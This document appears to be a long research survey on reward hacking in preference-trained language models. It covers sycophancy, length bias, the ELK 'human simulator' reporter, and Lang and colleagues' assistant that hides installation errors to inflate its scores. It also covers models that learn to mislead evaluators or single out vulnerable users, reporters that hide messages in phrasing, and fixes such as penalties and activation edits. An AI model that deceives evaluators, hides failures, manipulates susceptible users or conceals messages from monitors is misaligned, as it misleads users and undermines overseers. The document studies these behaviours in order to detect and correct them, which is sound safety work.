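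Another task in the study offers a rough comparison with an exploit that works by sounding certain. The policy had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticize its own answer. Because a grader also read the criticism, the policy could score higher by leaving out its doubts. Policies trained with reinforcement learning learned to do this, but the monitor found the intention in only about 1% of their reasoning, far less than for sycophancy. The second monitor would have found more in both tasks, and the two tasks define a stated intention differently. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that exploits that depend on beliefs are always harder to detect. A policy that treats users differently has a reason to mention them in its reasoning, which a policy that always sounds confident lacks.

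Biddulph and Carroll also had a language model delete the harmful instructions. In one example of Targeted Sycophancy, the edited text told the policy to reject delusions compassionately, whoever the user was. Across the study, editing lowered the reward used in training but raised a separate measure of good behavior. In Targeted Sycophancy, the edits worked about as well when the editing model received only a general definition of reward hacking.

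The method has limits. In most runs, the researchers asked the second model to look for reward hacks. Without that request, only one run on Targeted Sycophancy produced instructions that made the policy endorse trusting users' delusions more than 60% of the time. Some instructions also worked indirectly. One did not mention agreement and was to use terms such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the policy to support delusions with pseudoscience. The strategy was also readable partly because the prompt showed which users were trusting. Without such signs in the prompt, no instruction could have specified which users the policy should agree with.

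### Implied stances, soft endorsement and questions without agreed answers

Swap tests are harder to design when the user only implies a belief. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) adds a presupposition to a prompt, then swaps it for its opposite, and varies features such as how committed the user sounds. This works because the researchers write both versions. In ordinary conversations, a tester must first infer what the user believes, then write a version that implies the opposite without changing the facts. Two readers may disagree about what the user believes, and a wrong inference makes the comparison meaningless.

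A model can also please the user without giving an answer that the test counts as wrong. *FIGS* points out that *SycEval* passes a correct answer even if it includes unwarranted praise or examines the user's premises too leniently. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points to a related outcome, in which the user's belief turns a correct answer into an uncertain one. If a model would normally say that a remedy does not work but tells a believer that "the evidence is mixed", a test that checks only for the opposite answer will miss the change.

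*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) measures such soft endorsement by comparing a model's independent verdict with what it tells the user. The study used posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly or who defended unpopular opinions. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least likely to switch from blaming the user to clearing them, but still did so at a rate of 27.7%. On the opinions, many models moved from disagreement to partial agreement, or from partial agreement to taking no stance. The first of these shifts was least common in GPT-4o (13.2%) and Claude (17.6%).

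Counting these changes requires judging tone and emphasis, and some of the changes may be ordinary tact. An AI judge could do this cheaply, but it may share the bias it is supposed to measure. Parikh avoided AI judges for this reason by forcing models to answer yes or no, so the test could not measure soft endorsement.

A swap test can also be used on questions without an agreed answer. *CheatBench* (2026) asks models for the probability of a future event and compares the estimates they give to believers, skeptics and users who express no view. It divides each shift toward the user's view by the largest possible shift in that direction. If a model gives 40% to a neutral user, 55% to a believer and 30% to a skeptic, it has moved 15 of a possible 60 points toward the believer and 10 of a possible 40 toward the skeptic, so both shifts count as 25%. A stranger's opinion is little evidence about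 the event, so such shifts are hard to justify even though nobody knows the right probability.

The design still needs careful controls. *CheatBench* also asks models how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years, with or without a statement that the user is about to invest in an AI company. A lower estimate would please the investor. But in an earlier trial, the models lowered their estimates even for users who planned to bet against such companies and would have preferred higher ones. Part of the apparent agreement with investors may therefore have another cause.

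Moral questions are harder to test in this way because the user's account may contain facts that bear on the verdict, and reversing the user's stance can change those facts too. Some benchmarks also contain few moral questions. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far models defer to users' beliefs, but only four of the 246 propositions in its table of results by topic are moral. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +71 overall and −94 on those four, which are too few to show whether it treats moral claims differently.

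A swap test on the user also cannot detect a false answer that a model gives to believers and skeptics alike, because the comparison shows no difference. The researcher needs another way to find out that the answer is false.

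## Detecting exploits of errors the evaluator shares or cannot see

Researchers cannot detect a false answer from evaluators' scores if the evaluators share the error or cannot see the evidence against it. These cases are the best argument that belief exploits are inherently harder to detect than surface exploits.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the argument through an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The diamond's owner watches through a camera. The system includes a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted footage they would like best.

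Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief swap a diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera watching it so that the footage still shows a diamond. The owner would approve the footage because it looks as good as if the diamond were safe. But a model trained to predict the footage could hardly do so without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

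The obvious remedy is to ask the system. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do well in this training:

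- A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports that.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator both answer "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when a thief carries it off in full view. If the thief fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The training data contain no reliable examples of this case, because the trick would fool the labelers too.

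Suppose that people label 10,000 training questions. If every label is right, both reporters match all 10,000 and get the same training score. If people get 1% of the labels wrong, the simulator still matches all 10,000, but the translator matches only 9,900. Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that training on mistaken labels favors the reporter that copies the mistakes.

They say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator or the honest reporter, and they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would stay honest on hard ones. But they are looking for a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they find one plausible way for it to fail. The example shows that either reporter could get a perfect training score.

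### From the reporter to preference training

The same reasoning applies to a policy. In the earlier worked example, evaluators who wrongly believed B still gave the correct answer 1 point for quality, as if they could partly recognize it. Evaluators who have nothing to go on except their belief would give it no points at all. The case for an inherent difference is then:

1. On some questions, the evaluator's belief alone decides which answer scores higher.
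2. If the belief is true, a truthful policy and one that repeats the belief give the same answer and earn the same score. If it is false, the second policy earns more.
3. The scores therefore cannot show which of the evaluators' beliefs are false, or which high-scoring answers repeat them.
4. Anyone can measure the length of an answer without relying on the evaluator's beliefs about the subject.

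A reward model fitted to these evaluators' choices misses the same errors they do, as does a classifier or probe trained on their labels. More data of the same kind would not help. If a developer considers the two policies equally likely and then sees a million answers that both would have given, they should still consider them equally likely.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also reward a bad result because the evidence is out of their sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this case mathematically. A policy's actions lead to a sequence of events $\vec{s}$ with true value $G(\vec{s})$. The evaluator sees only some observations $\vec{o}$ and forms a belief $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$ about which events could have produced them. If each sequence of events always produces the same observations, the evaluator values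 it at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}').$$

Ordinary RLHF takes no account of the difference. Even with unlimited comparisons, it favors the policy with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, when developers want the highest average true value, $J$. The overestimation error of a sequence is $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, the amount by which the evaluator overrates it, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which the evaluator underrates it. With bars for averages, a policy $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

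$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Under this definition, evaluators overrate the policy's results by a larger margin and also give it higher scores. The policy does not have to intend anything.

In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator sees only the log. Suppose that a working installation is worth 6 points and a failed one −4. A failure with its error message suppressed is worth −5, because the user then wastes time looking for the fault. Half of all attempts fail. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. A hidden failure therefore looks like −1.25 points. The averages are:

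| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Although hiding errors makes the assistant worse, it raises the assistant's scores unless the evaluator believes that at least 80% of empty logs hide a failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

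Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. It says that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Overjustification means that a policy reduces how much evaluators underrate it, but has a lower true value. The proof rests on the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

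The first policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the second, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for the first. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the first policy must have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification.

Their example of overjustification is a kind of length bias. An evaluator prefers short logs but suspects that an assistant that reports nothing has skipped a step, so the assistant prints a long log of a successful installation. The evaluator's limited information can therefore lead to exploits that anyone can see as well as hidden ones.

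A developer who knew what evaluators believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues built a version of RLHF that takes the evaluator's belief into account, and tried it in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed. It found the best policy in three of them, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The evaluator's choices therefore show only an average value for the two, and a reward function that assigned a very high value to suppressing messages could fit every choice perfectly.

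In the example with the long log, by contrast, the evaluator's choices are enough to recover the true values, and small mistakes about what the evaluator believes cause only small mistakes in the recovered values. So whether an exploit can be found depends on which outcomes look alike to the evaluator, not just on whether beliefs affect the score.

### Independent checks and better-informed evaluators

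The argument from the vault depends on having no independent way to check the truth. For many questions, developers do have one, such as running a program, verifying a proof by computer, or looking up which country grew the most rice. The evaluator's belief need not decide the score on these questions.

These checks can be useful even if they cover few questions. If a policy's answers follow evaluators' false beliefs on 1% of questions, a developer who verifies the answers to 300 randomly chosen questions has a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer. But the questions people can verify are not a random sample. A policy might be accurate in arithmetic, where evaluators would notice mistakes, but repeat popular opinion about which diets prevent heart disease.

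The argument also assumes that human belief matches the truth in every training case. Developers can deliberately create cases where the two differ by giving a question with a known answer to evaluators who don't know the answer or who lack part of the evidence. In the vault example, the owner could stage a few thefts that don't show on the main camera but do show on a second one. The translator and the simulator would then give different answers, and the owner would know which was right.

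A critic can repeat the argument at the next level. A reporter trained on staged thefts might learn to report what a person with both cameras would conclude, and would then be wrong whenever a thief fooled both. Christiano and colleagues make a related objection to relying on additional sensors, which they think could fail against a sophisticated enough system. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors as protection from one's own AI. Improving the evaluators' knowledge removes some errors but cannot prove that all of them are gone.

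For today's language models, the first few improvements would help a lot. The crowd-workers whom Sharma and colleagues tested on common misconceptions could not look anything up, and a web search would probably have corrected many of their mistakes. Developers also don't need to inform every evaluator. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive evaluations by people who see everything with many cheap ones by people who don't.

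### Penalizing a model of the human

Another reply is to look inside the system. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, so it should contain something a direct translator lacks. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways to obtain an honest reporter, which received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Several entries tried to detect or penalize a model of the human inside the reporter.

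In one method, called "mind-blindness", developers first train a separate model to predict what a person would believe about a situation. They then train a detector to reconstruct that model's internal activations from the reporter's. Finally, they train the reporter to answer questions correctly while making the detector fail. The idea is that a dishonest reporter could easily keep information out of its answers, but could less easily simulate a person without leaving any trace of the simulation.

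The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* responds to such proposals by arguing that a reporter could contain a scrambled simulator. Cryptographers think it may be possible to rewrite a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can extract anything useful from its code. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the proposals in the contest. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's information, even a scrambled simulator could be simpler than an honest translator, and training might find it first.

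This objection also concerns the worst case. Nothing obvious in ordinary training would lead a network to scramble its calculations, but a penalty for detectable simulation would create pressure to do so. A detector is therefore safer to use for monitoring than as part of the reward.

A language model needs some understanding of its readers to explain a disease to a child, and a penalty on modelling people could remove that understanding along with the ability to simulate evaluators. The penalty also would not correct errors that the model itself has learned. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that represents the truth and a reporter that might conceal it. But a language model may repeat a medical myth because the myth is common in its training data, without representing either the truth or its evaluators' beliefs. An honest reporter would not correct that error either.

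Another entry suggests a test that does not require looking for a model of the human. In a series of hypothetical attempted thefts, the thief puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. A simulator would report a theft each time until that point, then abruptly switch to reporting that the diamond was safe. A translator's answers would hardly change, because the thefts are nearly identical.

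The Alignment Research Center doubts that this could be turned into a reliable training rule, because the predictor's internal state may change abruptly when the world changes only slightly, or change only slightly when the world changes a lot. For example, if the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the description but can reverse its meaning. Developers could still try a similar test on language models. They could plant the same mistake in a series of computer programs, make it harder for a reviewer to spot each time, and see whether the model stops reporting it at the point where reviewers stop noticing it.

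### Experiments on misleading answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story (from the QuALITY dataset) or a programming problem (from APPS). After RLHF, the models' answers were more convincing but no more correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs. Probes that could detect models deliberately built to mislead did not generalize to these models.

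The researchers also trained models with an ideal reward that depended only on whether the answer matched the known solution or the program passed every test. Correctness then increased, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the stories, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations did not convince them. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the persuasive wrong answers.

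Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the experiment's code. It cut each story to a short opening passage before giving it to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. The policy therefore had to guess most of the time, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

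They repeated one of the experiments with the full story available to both models. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training to more than 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, the chance rate for two answers. The training reward also rose, so the policy earned its higher scores by being right more often.

Missing text explains only part of the difference. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. They did not repeat the studies with human evaluators. For the programming task, they only inspected the setup and found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, but they would be surprised if this accounted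 for most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to represent people who do not have time to check an answer against a long text. They said they had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They also argued that shortening texts is common among companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories.

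The two sides largely agree that a reward model without access to the evidence rewarded arguments that sounded right, but they disagree about how typical that is. The original study is therefore reasonable evidence of what training can do when evaluators cannot check an answer, and weak evidence that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their repetition of the experiment supports the case for better-informed evaluators, since changing what the models could read had a large effect without anyone examining the policy's internals.

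### Models that single out susceptible users

An exploit can also escape notice because it affects very few people. Williams and Carroll (2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*) trained language models on simulated user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

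A model that manipulated every vulnerable user and no one else would misbehave in 2% of cases, which would barely change an average over all users. A tester who tried it with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable one, and would need about 150 users to reduce that chance to 5%. The researchers warn that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity may be insufficient. They also tried further safety training, and AI judges that filtered out harmful responses during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

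The study used simulated users, so it cannot show how often real feedback would have this effect. Its difficulty also differs from the one in the vault. A model can treat vulnerable users differently only if something in its input distinguishes them, and a tester who knew what that was could change it and see the behavior change. In the later experiments by Biddulph and Carroll, the optimized instructions named the kind of user to target. A policy could target surface exploits in the same way, for example by padding its answers only for users who rewarded length.

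### Whether people notice sycophantic advice

If users cannot recognize sycophancy, their ratings will not correct it. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a university news article about research published in *Science*, reports that participants described sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as objective at the same rate, and infers that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

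*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one of them, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. No group talked to a neutral AI, so the study cannot show whether people can tell a sycophantic AI from a neutral one. The researchers list the lack of a neutral group as a limitation and explain that people often took "neutral" responses as implicit approval.

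The comparison of objectivity comes from comments participants wrote afterwards. In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 7% of comments about the sycophantic AI and 8% of those about the disapproving one described it as objective or unbiased, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers call this a limited exploratory analysis because it misses people who thought the AI was objective but did not say so. More than nine in ten comments in each group did not mention the subject, so the similar percentages are poor evidence that participants could not tell the difference. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users are aware that models flatter them. The researchers were surprised that users did not realize how the flattery affected their judgment.

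In experiments, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and they still preferred to hear that they were right. Sycophancy also had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. A model trained on ratings like these would learn to side with users, whether or not the users recognized what it was doing.

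Advice about conflicts is hard to check against external truth, but sycophancy can still leave visible signs. In one study, an AI instructed to be sycophantic considered the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while one instructed to be disapproving did so much more often. GPT-4o labelled the messages, and two human annotators agreed with 85% and 94% of its labels in a sample of 100. The labelling did not require deciding who was right in the conflict. But the difference may be specific to the instructions these two AIs received, and a model that learned to avoid detection could mention the other person's feelings and still take the user's side.

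### Whether surface features can be hidden too

Surface features can also be hard to notice. One proposal in the ELK contest rewarded a reporter for answers useful to a second AI. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing and syntax without changing the meaning of its answers. If it could choose between two synonyms at 20 places in an answer, it could send any of about a million messages, and a human reader would see only ordinary prose. Only someone who knew the code could write a program to read the message from the text alone.

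A pattern in a model's output becomes a surface exploit if the evaluator rewards it. People might favor a certain rhythm without noticing, and a reward model or an AI judge could respond to patterns that no person perceives. Developers could correct for length because they already suspected that it influenced evaluators, but they cannot include a feature in a regression if nobody has thought to measure it.

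But there is a way to search for unknown surface exploits without knowing either the feature or the right answer. A developer can have a response reworded several times without changing its claims, then compare the scores. If $y$ and $y'$ make the same claims equally clearly, they have the same quality and match the evaluator's belief equally well, so

$$s(x,y,b) - s(x,y',b) = f(y) - f(y').$$

A large difference between the evaluator's scores for an answer and for a reworded version with the same meaning reveals a surface exploit, even on a question that nobody can answer. Checking that the meaning is the same takes care, but it does not require knowing whether the claims are true.

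No similar comparison works for a shared error. If a developer changes the answer from B to A, the quality and the belief bonus change together:

$$s(x,\text{A},b) - s(x,\text{B},b) = \big[q(x,\text{A}) - q(x,\text{B})\big] + \big[m(\text{A},b) - m(\text{B},b)\big],$$

assuming that the two answers are alike in style. The developer observes only the total, and cannot divide it into its two parts without knowing which answer is right. A swap test on the evaluators could show that the reward depends on their belief, but the result would be the same whichever answer was true.

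The developer can find a shared error only with evidence about the question itself, however well they analyze the scores. How often this is a problem in practice depends on how many questions lack such evidence. Many of the false claims in current sycophancy tests, such as the one about rice, are easy to look up.

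## Penalizing length and penalizing agreement

A developer who has found an exploit still has to cancel its reward without cancelling the credit that answers deserve. For length, the simplest method is to subtract points for every token:

$$r_{\text{length}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,n(y),$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response and $c$ is the price of each. With $c = 0.001$, a 500-token answer loses half a point. A program can work out the deduction without reading the prompt.

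Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a corresponding formula for agreement:

$$r_{\text{agree}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)\,F(x).$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the response endorses the user's stance and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if that stance is false and 0 otherwise. To apply this penalty, a developer has to know whether the response agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

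Theorem 6 of their paper gives the size of $\lambda$. The researchers look for a policy that agrees with false stances no more often than the base policy does, and that otherwise stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary training. They prove that exactly one policy meets this description, and that training on the corrected reward produces it if

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

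where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's agreeing and correcting responses.

In the earlier example, agreeing with a false belief earned 1 point and correcting it earned 0.5. Then $m_1 = e^{\beta}$ and $m_0 = e^{0.5\beta}$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}(\beta - 0.5\beta) = 0.5,$$

however strong the optimization. The penalty equals the lead that agreement had. Both kinds of response now earn 0.5 points, and the share that agree stays at 40% when it would otherwise have risen to 64% with $\beta = 2$.

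If rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on $\beta$. When agreeing always earns 1 point and correcting earns 3 points one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the formula gives a penalty of 0.40 with $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 2$ it gives no penalty, because training already makes agreement rarer.

This penalty only stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, so a policy that starts out agreeing with 40% of them will still do so afterwards. A developer who wants less agreement needs a larger penalty. In the first example, a penalty of 1 point with $\beta = 2$ lowers the share to 20%.

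Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false stances. This shared penalty keeps the rate of agreement unchanged only on average. Suppose that agreeing earns 1 point more reward than disagreeing on one prompt and the same reward on another, and that the base policy agrees 40% of the time on both. With $\beta = 2$, a shared penalty of about 0.55 keeps the average at 40%, but agreement rises to 62% on the first prompt and falls to 18% on the second.

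### The cost of ignoring the truth

A developer who could detect agreement but not falsehood might drop $F$ from the formula and penalize all agreement. To see the cost, take 100 prompts in which users state a belief, and suppose that 80 of them are right. Before training, the policy agrees with 90% of the true beliefs and 40% of the false ones, so it gives 72 + 12 = 84 correct answers. The reward model can't tell which users are right, and it gives 1 point for agreeing and 0.5 for disagreeing on every prompt. With $\beta = 2$, the expected numbers of correct answers after training are:

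| Penalty | User right (of 80) | User wrong (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 7.1 | 84.0 |
| 0.5, only where the user is wrong | 76.9 | 12.0 | 88.9 |
| 0.5, on all agreement | 72.0 | 12.0 | 84.0 |
| 1, only where the user is wrong | 76.9 | 16.1 | 92.9 |
| 1, on all agreement | 61.4 | 16.1 | 77.5 |

The larger penalty on all agreement adds 9 correct answers when the user is wrong and removes 15 when the user is right. A test that used only false beliefs would show the gain but not the loss.

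Penalizing agreement without checking whether the user is right does much less harm if the reward model can recognize a correct answer. Suppose instead that it gives 1 point for correctness and 1.2 for matching the user, as in the earlier worked example. When the user is right, agreeing earns 2.2 points and disagreeing earns 0. When the user is wrong, agreeing earns 1.2 and correcting earns 1. If the developer subtracts 1.2 points from all agreement, the correct answer earns 1 and the wrong answer earns 0 in both cases. Any deduction between 0.2 and 2.2 points would put the correct answer first. The developer doesn't have to supply the correct answers because the reward model can already recognize them.

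A fact-checker that sometimes errs can also be good enough. In the table's example, if a developer applies the 1-point penalty wherever a checker marks the user as wrong, and the checker misjudges 10% of claims at random, the policy gives 90.5 correct answers. The penalty is better than no penalty as long as the checker misjudges fewer than about 37% of claims. But the checker's mistakes may not be random. If it marks the popular myths that users believe as true, the penalty never applies to those myths, and the policy continues to endorse them 64% of the time.

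### Whether the fix is straightforward

Shapira and colleagues write that reducing sycophancy is "relatively straightforward given a reliable agreement detector", since developers can penalize the behavior directly. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues analyze the penalty only theoretically, and they leave open how much of the benefit of preference training a developer could keep while using it.

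The remark mentions the detector but not $F$. In a constructed test, the developer chose the beliefs and so knows which are false. For ordinary conversations, either someone has to check which beliefs are false, or the developer has to train on constructed prompts and hope the policy behaves the same way in ordinary conversations.

The researchers acknowledge that the detector is also a problem. It could be an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe of the model's activations. Any of these may not reliably distinguish neutrality from soft endorsement, and optimization may lead the policy to exploit the detector's systematic errors.

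For example, suppose that 30% of the base policy's responses endorse a false belief openly, 10% endorse it in a way the detector misses, such as by presenting only the evidence in its favour, and 60% correct it. Either kind of endorsement earns 1 point and a correction earns 0.5. If the detector found every endorsement, a penalty of 0.5 on each would exactly cancel the advantage over corrections. Because it misses the quiet ones, they rise from 10% of responses to 23% with $\beta = 2$ and 58% with $\beta = 5$. Total agreement rises from 40% to 49% and 72%, even though the open agreement that the detector measures becomes rarer. A length penalty based on token count avoids this problem, because a long response always has a high token count.

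### Removing length from a reward model

The fix for length by Fein and colleagues edits the reward model itself. Let $h$ be the vector of activations from which a reward model computes its score, and let $p$ be the average $h$ for long correct solutions minus the average for short ones, scaled to length 1. The edit replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p,$$

which removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $p$. If $p = (1, 0)$, for instance, then $h = (3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$.

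This edit is closely related to the length penalty. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $r = w \cdot h$, then the new score is

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

The reward model's internal measure of length, $p \cdot h$, replaces the token count, and $w \cdot p$ sets the penalty per unit of length. If the reward model scores long answers too low, the penalty is negative and the edit raises their scores. The procedure can therefore correct a bias in either direction, and the developer does not have to choose the size of the correction.

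To test it, Fein and colleagues had five reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. An unbiased model would choose correctly as often with the long correct solution as with the short one. The percentages of correct choices before and after the edit were:

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
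| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, strongly favoured long solutions. The other four undervalued them, which is the overcorrection noted earlier. The edit closed most of the gap in three of these four but had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

The edit reduced length bias most in DeBERTa, but this result is less impressive because DeBERTa had little besides length to base its rewards on. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 on RewardBench2, a general benchmark. Before the edit, DeBERTa scored 26% on that benchmark, whereas the other four reward models scored between 70% and 89%. It was choosing at chance between short solutions, and once it could no longer use length, it was at chance on long ones too.

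In the newer reward models, the correlation rose slightly after the edit, for example from 0.267 to 0.305 in Skywork-Llama-8B. These models had been penalizing long solutions, so a successful repair should raise the correlation slightly. The rise also shows that a correlation near zero is a poor target, because some long answers deserve their higher scores.

Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions. The edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. It made the newer models' scores less dependent on length but barely changed how often those models picked a correct answer.

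The method worked well on one other surface feature, hedging. Reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 9 to 31 percentage points less often when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" than when it was stated plainly. Removing the direction for hedging reduced this penalty to between −4 and 2 points.

### The same edit for agreement

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by including a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt. On questions they otherwise got right, the five models accepted between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of wrong suggestions.

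The researchers then computed a direction from responses that gave the suggested answer and responses that gave another. This direction represents agreement in general, whether or not the user is right, so removing it is much like penalizing all agreement. The effects resemble those in the example with 100 prompts. Averaged over four benchmarks, the percentages before and after the edit were:

| Reward model | Accepted a wrong suggestion (model right without it) | Accepted a right suggestion (model wrong without it) |
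|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67 → 64 | 44 → 29 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46 → 35 | 47 → 26 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26 → 18 | 44 → 26 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52 → 50 | 82 → 28 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29 → 24 | 39 → 27 |

The edit reduced acceptance of correct suggestions more than acceptance of wrong ones in all five models. On individual benchmarks, it sometimes increased acceptance of wrong suggestions. For example, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted 76% of wrong suggestions about mathematics before the edit and 89% after it.

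It is debatable whether the lost agreement was worth having. The right-hand column covers questions that the reward model got wrong by itself, so it had no independent way to detect that the user was right. Deferring to the user gave the correct result in these cases. That deference is valuable if most users are right, as in the example with 100 prompts, but a developer might gladly give it up if users are often wrong on questions the reward model cannot judge correctly by itself.

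For stated beliefs, a developer could separate these cases completely with a cruder fix, which is to delete the user's suggestion from the prompt before the reward model scores the answer. This would not require checking whether the user was right. The model would choose correctly on every question in the middle column, because Fein and colleagues selected those questions for being ones it gets right without the suggestion. On the questions in the right-hand column, it would lose all the help the suggestion had given it. The method works only if the developer can remove the opinion without changing the question, which is easy for "I think the answer is B" but often impossible for an implied stance. Even so, it suggests that the linear edit's failure is due more to the edit itself than to the nature of agreement with stated beliefs.

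Fein and colleagues offer further evidence that sycophancy is more complex than length. They trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that separated long from short answers scored 0.84 to 1.00. After they removed one direction from the activations, new classifiers scored only 0.51 to 0.77. Classifiers for sycophancy scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any removal.

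However, the length classifiers only had to detect length itself, whereas the sycophancy classifiers had to separate agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones, which requires some knowledge of the answer. The equivalent task for length would be to separate padding from useful detail. In terms of the formula, the length classifiers show that $n$ is easy to read from the activations and the sycophancy classifiers show that $F$ is hard to read, but neither result concerns $A$.

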